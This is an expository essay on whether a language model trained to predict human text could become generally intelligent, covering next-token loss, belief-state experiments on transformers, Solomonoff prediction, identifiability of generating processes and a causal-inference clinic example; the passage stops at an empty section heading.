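# Can a model become generally intelligent by fitting the processes that produced human text?

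## The argument and its four premises

A language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and estimates what comes next. The models behind products such as ChatGPT began this way, and since the early 2020s some researchers have argued that a program that predicted text well enough would be generally intelligent. They argue that people had to reason to write the text, so a program that reproduced the processes that produced it would reproduce that reasoning too. Whether this argument holds depends partly on the text and partly on how machines learn.

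The *corpus* is the body of text on which developers train a model. For large models, it is close to all the text on the internet. Software first cuts the corpus into *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. *Next-token prediction* means training the model to give high probability to each token, given the tokens before it. In an example from *Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous researcher Janus, the sentence "The answer is a question" yields four prediction tasks: the model must predict "answer" from "The", "is" from "The answer", and so on to the end of the sentence.

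Each exercise carries a penalty, called the *loss*: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came. With logarithms to base 2, a model that gave the right token a probability of one half pays 1 bit. At one in a hundred it pays about 6.6 bits, and at complete certainty it pays nothing. For a text of N tokens x₁ … x_N the average loss is

−(1/N) Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁).

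Training adjusts the model's parameters (many billions in a large model) to lower this number, then repeats the step on more text. The trained model can also generate text. The user supplies some opening words, and the software draws a token from the model's probabilities, appends it, and runs the model again on the longer text.

Training a language model means fitting a function to data. A function is a rule that gives one output for every input. For a language model, the input is the text so far and the output is a probability for every possible next token. Fitting the function means adjusting its parameters until the outputs agree with the recorded cases, which can happen in more than one way. For example, someone who hangs weights on a spring and records how far it stretches can keep a table of the measurements or draw a straight line through them. Both match the measurements, but only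 the line gives an answer for a weight that wasn't tested. Janus makes the same point about physics: with unlimited observations from every starting condition, one could predict by counting what followed what, but where the world is regular, a law holds the same information in far less space.

For text, the model has to recover the *generating process*, which is whatever produced the text, including the writer's reasoning, the writer's circumstances and the part of the world the text describes. The *right function* reproduces this process on new inputs and under changed conditions, not only on the recorded text. The New Atlantis' *The Era of Predictive AI Is Almost Over* describes an early hint, from 2017, that training can recover at least a small part of this process. Alec Radford, a researcher at OpenAI, trained a model to predict the next character in 82 million Amazon reviews. The model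 also turned out to be a state-of-the-art detector of whether a review was favourable, because knowing that a reviewer is angry helps in guessing the next letter. The argument extends this case from a reviewer's mood to a writer's reasoning.

A *base model* is a language model trained only to predict the next token. Given "Once upon a time, a brave hero", it continues the story. Given a question, it may answer or continue in the style of the question, since both occur in text. Developers also train current frontier systems with reinforcement learning, which scores the model's attempts and uses the scores to train it further, and commonly on images and sound. The abilities of those systems therefore do not directly test the argument, which concerns text prediction alone.

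### Where the argument comes from

Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was estimating next-letter probabilities around 1950, but for a long time engineers valued better text prediction mostly because it improved other software. "Exploring the Limits of Language Modeling", a 2016 Google Brain paper that Janus singles out, discusses gains in speech recognition and translation, but not what a model would have to be like if its predictions kept improving indefinitely. The earliest discussion of that question that Janus knew of was a terse 2019 forum post about GPT-2, one of OpenAI's first large language models.

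Conjecture, the AI safety company where Janus then worked, published *Simulators* in September 2022, almost three months before ChatGPT appeared. Janus considers the neglected limit and argues that if a model's loss on unseen text keeps falling, the model must in that limit be learning every pattern that language carries, including common-sense reasoning, the pursuit of goals, and the use of everything people have written down. Such a model could hold a conversation and pass the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a machine from a person by exchanging messages with them.

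Janus thinks that what a model can learn from a corpus is bounded by "the conditional structure of the universe implicated by their sum", not by the ability of the best writer in it. "Their sum" refers to all the recorded examples taken together, and "conditional structure" means what to expect under which conditions. A reader's follow-up to the essay makes explicit the thesis that, in the limit, models optimised to minimise predictive loss on humanity's text converge towards general intelligence.

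The argument depends heavily on the phrase "in the limit". Janus sets aside whether current methods could approach that limit, and lists two difficulties without resolving them. The first is that the text before a token usually contains far too little information to determine the real process that led to the token. The second is that several different "laws" might predict the training text equally well but give different predictions for cases outside it.

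The best-known statement of the idea comes from a 2023 interview with Ilya Sutskever, then chief scientist of OpenAI. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested that next-token prediction might match human performance but never surpass it. Sutskever disagreed. "Predicting the next token well means that you understand the underlying reality," he said, meaning the reality that led to the token. He argued that a model can compress the statistics of text only by capturing what in the world creates them. Since people create them, and people have thoughts, feelings and ideas, he concluded that a model could deduce all of those from next-token prediction.

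Sutskever was more careful than later quotations of him suggest. In the same interview, he thought it "quite likely" that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would not take the exact form of the paradigm of the time. According to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), he later said the "age of scaling" ran from 2020 to 2025 and expected another age of research to follow. Someone can believe that good prediction requires understanding and still doubt that enlarging text predictors is the way to reach AGI.

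*How far can next-token prediction take us?* (2024), a blog post, objects that Sutskever's statement conflates the minds of the people who write with the world they write about, both of which give rise to the tokens. The blogger thinks a predictor may well approximate the writers' concepts but lacks their access to the world. This seems a fair reading of the interview, where "underlying reality" shifts from meaning the world to meaning people's thoughts within a few sentences. But the objection is too hasty about text itself. Janus points out that many tokens, such as the year in a timestamp, are better described as reports on how things stand than as the product of anybody's deliberation. The objection does establish that "text records human reasoning" and "text records the world" are separate claims, and that evidence for one is not evidence for the other.

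### The premises

Written out, the argument has four premises.

1. Prediction: the best predictor of text must represent the processes that produced the text.
2. Record: text carries enough trace of human reasoning and of the world.
3. Attainment: a trainable model can find the function that the best predictor would use.
4. Sufficiency: a system with those functions is generally intelligent.

If all four premises are true, a model can become generally intelligent by fitting the processes behind human text. They are listed separately because any one of them can be false while the others are true.

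The prediction premise is about an ideal predictor, so it could still be true even if nobody can build anything close to one. As in the Amazon case, the reasoning is that if a fact about the writer or the world affects the next token, a predictor that ignores the fact will have higher loss. Some supporters instead derive the premise from a general claim that modelling is transitive: if language models the world, then a model of language also models the world.

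Even if that is right, a model can learn only as much as the data contain. A perfect predictor of a corpus containing only the moves of Go games would have to play as its players played, but it would not need to know when Rome fell. The argument works only if nearly everything that people can do with their minds leaves some trace in human text. A corpus is *complete* for a given task when it carries enough information to determine how the generating process would behave on that task. The same library might be complete for long division but not for tuning a violin by ear. The record premise is that human text is complete for enough of the tasks that matter.

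The attainment premise concerns what training finds, rather than what the data determine. Even if the right function exists and the corpus singles it out, a real network may miss it. The network has a limited number of parameters and a finite sample of text, and training improves it in small steps without information about where the best solution lies. It could settle on a patchwork of shortcuts that scores nearly as well on ordinary text, closer to the table of spring measurements than to the line. Janus leaves this premise open by setting aside whether the current paradigm can approach the limit.

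Sufficiency is partly a matter of definition, but there is also a difference between having a function and being a system that uses it. A predictor only returns probabilities when given text, so to get anything done with it, someone has to run it repeatedly, starting from a prompt. Janus distinguishes the trained model, which the essay calls a simulator, from the characters and processes that appear in the text it generates, much as the laws of physics are distinct from an animal governed by them. On this account, the competence belongs to the characters. The same network can fail a test under one prompt and pass it under another, and it is not obvious which performance should count as the intelligence of "the system".

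### Two readings of general intelligence

Sutskever told Patel that AGI is an ambiguous term and that the average college undergraduate would qualify as one. That is a sensible threshold, but it doesn't specify what makes the undergraduate qualify. Researchers have given two main answers, breadth of competence and efficiency in acquiring skills, and the two bear on different premises.

Legg and Hutter (2007) give the classic statement of breadth in *Universal Intelligence*. They condensed psychologists' definitions into one: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their framework, an agent is anything that sends actions to an environment and receives observations and rewards. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins land, and keeps the coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best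 policy is always to guess one head. If the coins are heavily biased, an intelligent player will notice after some rounds and change the guess. Breadth in this sense includes learning, because an agent that meets a wide range of environments cannot know them all beforehand.

A more recent proposal, *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), replaces "environments" with a list of abilities. It defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". The list comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of human mental abilities that psychologists built from a century of test results. It has ten abilities, each worth 10% of the total score: general knowledge, reading and writing, mathematics, on-the-spot reasoning, working memory, long-term memory storage, long-term memory retrieval, visual processing, auditory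 processing and speed. It excludes physical skills. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, but those figures are now dated, and neither system was a base model.

Breadth makes the record premise harder to defend, because the corpus has to be complete for every ability on the list. A program that handles only text loses the 20 points for vision and hearing, and some of the tests of working memory and speed also use pictures or sound. A defender can reasonably restrict the claim to tasks that one person could set another in writing, but this leaves out part of what Hendrycks and colleagues mean by general intelligence.

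Long-term memory storage, on which both GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored zero, is a different problem because a model whose parameters stay fixed after training keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, however good its corpus was. This counts against sufficiency, as does an ambiguity that *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds in this family of definitions. They do not state whether performing well when prompted is enough, which matters a great deal for a text predictor because it does nothing unprompted.

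*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) rejects humans as the standard for general intelligence because human cognition is not general in any meaningful way. That claim about human cognition is probably true, and Chollet (2019) had already argued for it in *On the Measure of Intelligence*. People are very good at finding the shortest route through a small set of points, but do worse than a crude rule of thumb when asked for the longest. Chollet nevertheless kept the human standard, because any measure of intelligence needs some range of tasks, and the tasks that matter to people are the only range anyone can currently assess. General intelligence in this sense is competence across the cognitive tasks that people can do, which does not imply that people can do every task.

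Chollet's own definition is stricter, and the efficiency reading comes from it. He defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns its built-in knowledge and experience into new skills, over some range of tasks and allowing for how much those tasks differ from what it has met before. He distinguishes intelligence from skill at a task, which is its product. A person who plays chess well had to learn the game, using an ability that would also help them learn other things. A chess program doesn't need that ability, because its developers can give it as much skill as they like through unlimited built-in knowledge or unlimited training data.

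This reading mainly challenges the sufficiency premise. A model trained on trillions of tokens might reproduce every skill on record and still be slow to learn one that isn't, or unable to learn it at all. Chollet would give the model little credit for the recorded skills, because it had so much experience to draw on. A natural reply is that people also learn in writing. They ask beginners' questions on forums, keep notebooks, and correct themselves halfway down a page. If the process behind such text includes learning, then the right function includes it too, and a system that had the function would be able to learn. This reply may well be correct, but it makes the argument depend more on the record premise, because the corpus must then show how people learn as well as what they know.

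## What a perfect predictor of text has to represent

Information theory determines exactly what a perfect predictor of text outputs. The prediction premise depends on what the predictor must contain to produce those outputs, which is harder to establish.

### The lowest possible loss

Take any stretch of text and ask what token comes next. Let P(x) be the true probability of token x, meaning how often x would follow if the generating process could start again from the same text many times. Let Q(x) be the model's probability. The model's expected loss is −Σ P(x) log Q(x), and adding and subtracting Σ P(x) log P(x) splits it in two:

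−Σ P(x) log Q(x) = −Σ P(x) log P(x) + Σ P(x) log [P(x)/Q(x)] = H(P) + KL(P‖Q).

H(P) is the *entropy*, which measures how unpredictable the next token is given only the text so far. It doesn't depend on Q, so training can't lower it. KL(P‖Q), the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, is the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities. If the next token is the result of a fair coin toss, the entropy is 1 bit. A model that assigns 90% to heads and 10% to tails has an expected loss of about 1.74 bits, of which 0.74 is divergence.

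The divergence is never negative. Since ln y ≤ y − 1 for every positive y, Σ P ln(Q/P) is at most Σ Q − Σ P, which is zero, and it equals zero only if Q matches P for every token. Only the true conditional distribution therefore reaches the minimum. A model reaches the lowest possible average loss over all text only if it gives the true distribution after every stretch of text that can occur. The loss does not constrain the model's predictions after text that never occurs.

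A perfect predictor in this sense is often unsure. *Aren't AIs just predicting the next token?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of a transcript in which a physics professor thinks silently before answering a student's question. It argues that predicting the answer means predicting the silent thoughts, so an AI that could predict a novel answer must reason about physics at least as well as the professor. The decomposition supports a more limited claim. If the answer depends on a letter that the professor read that morning and the predictor can't see, the perfect predictor spreads its probability over the possible answers, and this uncertainty is part of the entropy. But if the answer follows from the question by physics that the professor reliably gets right, the entropy is low, and a predictor that can't do the physics has a higher loss than the perfect one.

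### Tracking who is speaking

A small example shows what matching the true distribution involves. Suppose that a corpus consists of transcripts in which one person answers a series of true-or-false questions. Half the transcripts come from experts, who are right 90% of the time, and half from novices, who guess and are right 50% of the time. Nothing in the text says which is which. After three right answers, Bayes' rule gives

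P(expert) = 0.5 × 0.9³ / (0.5 × 0.9³ + 0.5 × 0.5³) = 0.729 / 0.854 ≈ 0.854,

and the best forecast that the fourth answer will be right is

0.854 × 0.9 + 0.146 × 0.5 ≈ 0.841.

Before any answers, the best forecast was 0.7. A predictor that ignored the record and kept forecasting 0.7 would have an average loss 0.078 bits higher than necessary on the fourth answer. If that answer is wrong, the probability that the speaker is an expert drops to 0.538 and the next forecast to 0.715. To reach the minimum loss, the predictor must have some internal state that changes with the evidence about who is speaking.

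The predictor's internal state need not contain anything labelled "expert". A running count of right and wrong answers is enough to compute every forecast in the example, and so is a very long table of possible records. In the prediction premise, "represent" can therefore only mean that the predictor's internal state differs wherever the correct forecasts differ. *Predictive Latents for Autoregressive Language Models* (Hong, 2026) proves that, for next-token prediction in general, if a model's internal state is the same for histories with different correct forecasts, no later processing can separate them, and the loss stays above the entropy.

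The transcript records each answer as "true" or "false", so a predictor has to know which answer is right to put 0.841 on it. It also needs to know this to judge the earlier answers. A predictor with no knowledge of the subject would have to put one half on each word, which would add 0.37 bits to its loss on the fourth answer if both words are right equally often. In this example, knowing the subject reduces the loss almost five times as much as knowing who is speaking. This supports the argument, because the larger reduction comes from representing the writer's competence rather than a superficial fact about the writer.

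### Belief states

Computational mechanics, which physicists developed to study the limits of prediction in chaotic systems, generalises the example. It describes a source as a *hidden Markov model*, a machine that moves between hidden states and emits a token at each move, with fixed probabilities. An observer sees the tokens but not the states. The probabilities of the hidden states, given the tokens so far, are called the observer's *belief state*. In the example above, the belief state is (0.854, 0.146).

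When a new token x arrives, the belief state η changes to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities of emitting x while moving from each state to each other state, and **1** is a column of ones. In other words, the observer multiplies the old probabilities by how well each possible move accounts for the token, then rescales them to add up to one.

*Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates why a perfect predictor has to represent more than the odds for the next token. Its example is a source that repeats 0, 1 and then a random bit. An observer who joins partway through and sees "01" knows that the random bit is next. One who sees "10" can't tell whether the 0 is the random bit or the start of a new cycle. Both should give even odds on the next bit, but the bit after that is certain to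 be 0 in the first case and is 0 only a quarter of the time in the second. An observer who treated the two cases as the same because the odds for the next bit are equal would make worse forecasts one step later.

The general theorem is that an optimal predictor must distinguish any two histories that give different probabilities for the whole future, even if they give the same probabilities for the next token. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) uses this requirement to define a belief state as any summary of the past that predicts the future as well as the whole past does.

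The theorem applies directly to recurrent networks, which carry forward a summary of earlier tokens and can't access the tokens themselves again. Transformers, the design behind current large language models, can access all the earlier tokens in their context at every step, so they could in principle compute a distinction only when they need it. Shai and colleagues therefore tested the hypothesis that transformers represent belief states.

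Shai and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict the next token from a source called Mess3, which has three hidden states and three kinds of token. Each belief state is a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one hidden state, and repeated updating produces points that form a fractal. The researchers recorded the network's 64 internal numbers at each position and fitted a linear map from them to the correct belief states. The map recovered the fractal, which emerged gradually during training. It collapsed when they shuffled the pairing of belief states with inputs, so the fitting procedure had not created it.

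In Mess3, each belief state has its own next-token probabilities, so the network might have stored only the forecasts. To test this, Shai and colleagues used a source that emits two random bits and then a third bit that is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. This source has 36 belief states, and many of them share the same next-token forecast. Although the network was trained to predict only one token ahead, it kept information that mattered only for later tokens. The distances between its internal representations matched the distances between belief states with an R² of 0.95 (1 would be a perfect fit), but matched those between next-token forecasts with an R² of only 0.31.

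This is strong evidence about very small systems. The sources had three to five hidden states. For natural language, Shai and colleagues expect the full belief state to be too large to fit inside the network, which would have to compress it. Nobody knows what the compression would discard. They also cite a hand-built transformer that predicts the three-bit source perfectly without laying out its belief states in this linear way. So training tends to produce this layout, but good prediction doesn't strictly require it.

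*Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) later studied how a transformer computes the beliefs. It found that attention, the operation that brings in information from earlier positions, applies a restricted version of the updating rule to many positions at once.

In *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, Balcells, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested six openly available, full-sized language models. They gave the models 20,000-token sequences of letters generated by 40 hidden Markov models, 30 of them newly designed, and could read the belief states from the language models' activations with a best R² between 0.83 and 0.99. When they replaced an internal belief with one from a different sequence, the forecasts changed to match, which did not happen when they used a random belief.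 Yet the output forecasts of the model they studied most closely were typically only as good as those of a rule that uses the last three to five letters. The language models may also have been trained on more than text prediction, so the experiment doesn't isolate what prediction alone produces.

### Writers as hidden states

If the hidden state behind a text is partly a person, the theory implies that a good predictor will keep track of that person. Andreas (2022) makes this case for language models in *Language Models as Agent Models*, beginning with an imaginary encyclopedia. Some of its contributors believe one set of propositions, others believe a different set, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article is written by one contributor and is unsigned.

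Andreas generated 10,000 such articles, each a string of ten propositions, and trained a small recurrent network to predict them, without giving it any information about authors. The encyclopedia as a whole contradicts itself, but the network learned that individual articles usually don't. After five tokens, a linear readout of its internal state identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for the first type, 89% of the propositions it wrote were ones that this type believes.

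For real text, Andreas uses an account from the philosophy of action, in which people form intentions from their beliefs about the world and their desires about how it should be. Some of those intentions lead them to write. A corpus records only the writing, but Andreas claims that language models "sometimes" infer approximate, partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions behind it, which then affect what the models write. The claim does not imply that the model itself is an agent with beliefs. The trained encyclopedia network had no consistent view of its toy world, though it could continue an article as someone with a consistent view would.

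*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes the same idea in terms of a *persona*, the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Because these are consistent, inferring them makes the speaker's text easier to predict. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025), in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning*, show more generally that a model trained on sequences from a mixture of sources must adapt as it reads, since the early tokens are evidence about which source it is reading. Base models show some sign of this mixture, as *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that they continue Reddit conversations in more varied ways than the same models do after further training.

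Most text involves more than one person, and the number of possible combinations of hidden states multiplies with each person added. *Beliefs in feedback* (Ehrlich, Baltieri and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers on artificial agents whose outputs serve as one another's inputs. The networks represented a separate belief about each agent, which a linear map could recover with an R² of at least 0.992. In one set-up with five agents, separate beliefs need only 40 dimensions, compared with 59,048 for a single joint belief.

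The saving can disappear when part of the exchange is missing. In another set-up, removing one agent's outputs from the data increased the ideal belief state from 8 dimensions to about 22. Human text leaves out much of what people do between sentences, so it may be harder to predict than a full record.

These experiments support the prediction premise, but they do not show a network recovering anyone's reasoning. The hidden state in the encyclopedia was one of three labels. Ehrlich and colleagues also prove that any joint process can be described as two agents in a feedback loop, so finding such a description does not show that agents produced the data. The theory allows hidden states of any size. Someone halfway through a proof has a hidden state that includes the step they are about to take, and a perfect predictor would have to distinguish it from other states whenever the text so far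 gives evidence about it. Nobody has checked a network against a known correct answer in this case, because nobody can write down the correct belief state for a person.

### A predictor that needs no head start

Everything so far takes the true distribution as given. A real learner has to find it from the text, and in the 1960s Ray Solomonoff showed that, in principle, a single method works for every computable source. Chedid (2026), in *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention*, sets out the construction. Take a universal computer and feed it random bits as its program. The probability that its output begins with a string x is

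M(x) = Σ 2^(−|p|),

where the sum runs over the minimal programs p that produce x and |p| is the length of p in bits. "Minimal" means that the computer needs every bit of p to get as far as x. Each extra bit halves a program's weight, so short explanations count for more. To predict, the method keeps every program consistent with the text so far and averages their forecasts.

If the real source has a computable probability distribution μ, some program computes it, and that program has a fixed share of the total weight. So M(x) ≥ c·μ(x) for every string x, where c depends on μ but not on x. Taking logarithms shows that the total loss of Solomonoff's predictor is at most −log₂ c bits higher than that of a predictor that used μ from the start, however long the text. This constant is roughly the length of the shortest program for μ. If that program were a billion bits long, the excess over ten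 trillion tokens would average no more than 0.0001 bits per token, and this limit would keep falling as the text got longer.

This is the best formal support for the idea that prediction alone can recover a generating process. The predictor starts with no information about people or physics, yet with enough text its forecasts come to match those of a predictor that knows the process. However, it never has to settle on one program, because several programs may keep producing the same forecasts forever.

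Nobody can run Solomonoff's predictor. Computing M(x) requires knowing which programs eventually produce x, and some programs run forever without producing it. Alan Turing proved that no general procedure can tell which programs will stop, and the same obstacle applies here. Running more programs for longer can raise a lower bound on M(x), but one can never know how much is still missing. The guarantee therefore does not carry over to transformers. Chedid notes that there is no general mathematical equivalence between transformers and Solomonoff's predictor.

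### From language to the world

A shorter argument for the prediction premise is that modelling is transitive. People write "dogs are mammals" more often than "dogs are reptiles" because dogs are mammals, so language is a model of the world. Supporters conclude that a model of language is also a model of the world.

If "models" meant "matches perfectly", this would be valid. But language fits the world only partly, and partial fits need not carry over. Correlation, which measures how closely two quantities vary together, shows how badly this can go. If A correlates with B at r and B correlates with C at s, the correlation between A and C can be as low as

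rs − √((1 − r²)(1 − s²)).

When r and s are both 0.7, this is 0.49 − 0.51 = −0.02, so the text can correlate fairly strongly with both the facts and the model even if the model and the facts are uncorrelated. Suppose that what people write depends equally on the facts and on habits of speech unrelated to the facts. A model that learned only the habits would correlate with the text at about 0.7, as would the facts, but the model would contain no information about the facts.

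The prediction premise avoids this failure because it concerns a perfect predictor. If r is 1, the correlation between A and C is exactly s, so a perfect predictor has the same connection to the world as the text, including any defects. It can't get more information about the world from the text than the text contains, a limit called the data-processing inequality. The record premise therefore has to establish whatever connection to the world the argument needs, and transitivity adds nothing further.

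Text primarily preserves what people say. Andreas discusses TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen because their most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a language model answered about 38% of them truthfully, and larger models did worse than smaller ones. When the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", the figure rose to 58%. With a prompt full of conspiracy theories, it fell below 20%. Better prediction of typical writers evidently made the models repeat typical mistakes. But the text also preserved how more careful people answer, and the models learned some of that too.

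### How much rare reasoning counts

A perfect predictor must get every token's probability right, including the rare tokens that depend on careful reasoning. But that reasoning may lower the average loss very little. Suppose it decides one token in every 10,000 and lowers the loss there by 5 bits, by raising the probability given to the right token from 1 in 32 to 1. Averaged over all tokens, the reduction is 5/10,000 = 0.0005 bits per token, so a model could come that close to the lowest possible loss with none of this reasoning.

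Even where reasoning applies, it can improve prediction only slightly. In one of Chedid's examples, a word has a probability of 0.70 under one explanation of the text and 0.69 under its rival. Working out which explanation is right might take great insight but would hardly change the prediction.

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), the independent essayist Gwern Branwen drew a more hopeful conclusion from the small size of such gains. A model first learns which letters and words are common, then grammar, and then more and more about the subject matter. Once it has learned everything easy, the remaining errors take real understanding to correct. On this view, the last small reductions in loss require the deepest abilities, so a tiny improvement late in training may reflect a large gain in ability.

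This is compatible with the arithmetic, and in the ideal limit Branwen is right. Over ten trillion tokens, 0.0005 bits per token comes to 5 billion bits, so in Solomonoff's accounting a reasoning program of up to about 600 megabytes would save at least as many bits as it takes up. But his conclusion holds only if the easy gains have run out, and for real text they may never do so. A corpus contains so many rare names, dates and stock phrases that a model can save the same 0.0005 bits per token by memorising a few more of them. The size of a late improvement therefore doesn't show whether the model learned to reason or memorised more text. To find out, researchers have to measure its performance on the tokens that depend on reasoning, because those tokens barely affect the average over the whole corpus.

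## When different processes leave the same text

A predictor can match the distribution of a corpus exactly without having the process that produced it. Suppose that every addition in a corpus has a total below 100. The writer may have used ordinary addition, or may have added and then kept only the last two digits, as a two-digit counter does. Both methods produce "23 + 45 = 68" and every other sum in the corpus. They differ only when the total is 100 or more. For 60 + 70, ordinary addition gives 130 and the counter gives 30. More text of the same kind would therefore never show which method the writer used.

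The record premise holds only if such cases are rare for the tasks that matter. Testing it requires a definition of a "complete" corpus that doesn't assume success. If "complete" means containing whatever a model needs for general intelligence, then a model that learned everything in a complete corpus would be generally intelligent by definition. The claim would be true even if no such corpus could exist, and we would learn nothing from it about the text people have actually written.

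A more useful definition compares processes. Let f be the process that really produced the text, let F be the set of all processes that might have produced it, and let D(f) be the probability distribution over texts that f gives rise to. Then:

- The corpus is *complete* for a task, relative to F, if every process g in F with D(g) = D(f) behaves as f does on that task.
- The process f is *identifiable* within F if no other process g in F has D(g) = D(f).

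Both definitions refer to the whole distribution. A model would need unlimited text to learn it exactly, and a finite corpus adds sampling error.

If the process is identifiable, the corpus is complete for every task. A corpus can also be complete for a particular task when the process isn't identifiable, because the processes that fit the text may differ only in ways that don't affect that task. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (Kong, Dexheimer and Schmidt-Hieber, 2026) describes text as the product of two functions. A linguistic function, shared by all documents, makes "nice" more likely than "cat" after "Yesterday, the weather was". A context function, which changes from document to document, makes "beer" more likely in a story set in a bar. In this model, different pairs of functions can give the same probabilities for text. Which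 pair is correct doesn't matter for predicting more documents of the same kind, but it would matter to someone who wanted to know how the text would change if the context changed and the language didn't.

A corpus is incomplete for a task if even one rival process in F leaves the same text but behaves differently on the task, so proving the corpus complete means ruling out every such rival. If F contains every conceivable process, this is impossible for any task that goes beyond the corpus. For example, there is always a conceivable process that adds correctly in every recorded case and wrongly in the next. The record premise therefore always depends on some limit on which processes F includes.

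### Averaging over what nobody wrote down

Let z stand for the circumstances that affected the next token but that nobody recorded, such as a fact the writer had noticed, an intention or an unwritten step of reasoning. The perfect predictor from the last section then outputs an average:

p(next | text) = Σ_z p(next | text, z) p(z | text).

Corielli (2026), in *The Need for an External Observer*, contrasts this average with the full process p(next | text, z), which depends on the actual circumstances z. Corielli drew the distinction in an earlier paper, *When Is Next-Token Prediction Useful?*, which examines when the average can replace the full process. It can when the text is a *sufficient statistic* for z, meaning that z adds no information about the next token once the text is known. This can hold even if the text doesn't reveal z. Someone copying out a multiplication table may be bored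 or cheerful, and a reader can't tell which from the table, but the next entry is the same either way.

Corielli expects programming to come closer to this condition than open-ended factual writing. In programming, much of what matters is in the text itself, in the earlier code, tests and error messages.

The companion paper examines what happens when the condition fails. A source has two hidden modes. In one it strictly alternates between 0 and 1, and in the other it tosses a fair coin for every symbol. Suppose a predictor sees 0, 1, 0, 1 and correctly assigns an 80% probability to the alternating mode. It then gives a probability of 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9 that the next symbol will be 0. If the source was in fact tossing coins, the right probability was 0.5, and the forecast had an entropy of 0.47 bits instead of 1 bit. Corielli calls the difference a sufficiency gap and proves it remains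 even for a predictor with unlimited capacity and perfect training.

Corielli describes such a predictor as overconfident, which is true only in hindsight. Across all the cases where it sees this evidence, the source is alternating 80% of the time, and the forecast of 0.9 is correct 90% of the time. A person who saw only the same symbols could do no better. The example does show that a model can fit text perfectly and still be unable to tell which of two situations it is in, and that its confidence doesn't indicate when this is happening. Engineers can flatten the model's probabilities during text generation by raising a setting called temperature, but this doesn't help, because it makes the model more cautious when the source is a coin and more often wrong when the source is alternating.

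Retrieval and tools help because they bring in new evidence about z. Retrieval gives the model more documents, while a tool, such as a program that runs code or queries a database, can provide information that no document contains. Suppose that, in the same example, an outside signal identifies the correct mode with probability γ. If the signal indicates coins, the predictor will consider coins more likely than alternation only if γ is greater than 80%, the probability it had given to alternation. At γ = 0.7, the probability of alternation falls only to 63%. At γ = 0.9, it falls to 31%, and the forecast for the alternating symbol falls from 0.9 to 0.65. The forecast reaches 0.5 only if the signal is perfect.

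The model must also have learned to use such a signal as evidence, which Corielli lists as a separate requirement. A retrieved laboratory report is no use to a predictor that has never learned how laboratory reports bear on what comes next. A text predictor has to learn this from the corpus, even if the report itself comes from elsewhere.

### A clinic that never records severity

An unrecorded circumstance does more harm when someone uses the predictor to choose an action. Suppose a clinic's notes list only whether each patient got a drug and whether the patient recovered. Half the patients are severely ill. The doctors can see which ones but don't record it, and they give the drug to 80% of the severe patients and 20% of the mild ones. The drug helps both groups, raising the recovery rate from 30% to 50% among severe patients and from 80% to 90% among mild ones.

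Of the patients who get the drug, 80% are severe, so the notes show a recovery rate of

0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 58%

with the drug, and

0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 70%

without it. A perfect predictor of the notes gives exactly these figures. But if the clinic gave the drug to everyone, half of those treated would be severe, and 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 = 70% would recover. If it gave the drug to no one, 55% would. Anyone who took the predictor's forecasts as advice would withhold a drug that works.

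In the formula above, the predictor averages over p(z | drug), the distribution of severity among patients whom doctors chose to treat. But the decision depends on p(z), the distribution among all patients. The notes aren't enough to tell these distributions apart, because a very different clinic would have produced the same notes. In that clinic, every patient is alike, doctors toss a coin to decide whom to treat, and the drug lowers the chance of recovery from 70% to 58%.

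| | Clinic with hidden severity | Clinic with coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| Recovery in the notes, with the drug | 58% | 58% |
| Recovery in the notes, without the drug | 70% | 70% |
| Recovery if everyone gets the drug | 70% | 58% |
| Recovery if no one gets the drug | 55% | 70% |

Both clinics treat half their patients, so the full distribution of notes is the same at each. The notes are enough to predict further notes, but even a billion more would not help decide whom to treat. They show only that between 29% and 79% of patients would recover if everyone were treated. The lower figure assumes that none of the patients who went without the drug would have recovered on it, and the upper figure assumes that all of them would have.

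In *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (2022), the computer scientist Elias Bareinboim and three colleagues proved that this problem is general. They use Judea Pearl's ranking of questions into three levels. The lowest level covers associations, such as how often treated patients recover. The second covers interventions, such as how many patients would recover if everyone got the drug. The third covers counterfactuals, such as whether a particular patient who died would have lived if treated. Their *causal hierarchy theorem* states that for almost every causal process, knowing all the answers at one level is not enough to answer every question at the next. "Almost every" means that a process drawn at random has zero probability of being an exception.

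Causal questions can still be answered without contradicting the theorem. If the notes had recorded severity, and the reader knew that severity was the only thing affecting both treatment and recovery, the reader could average the groups' recovery rates with equal weight and get the correct 70% and 55%. But the claim that nothing else affects both is an assumption about the process, and it has to come from outside the notes, possibly from other text.

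### When the model's own words become evidence

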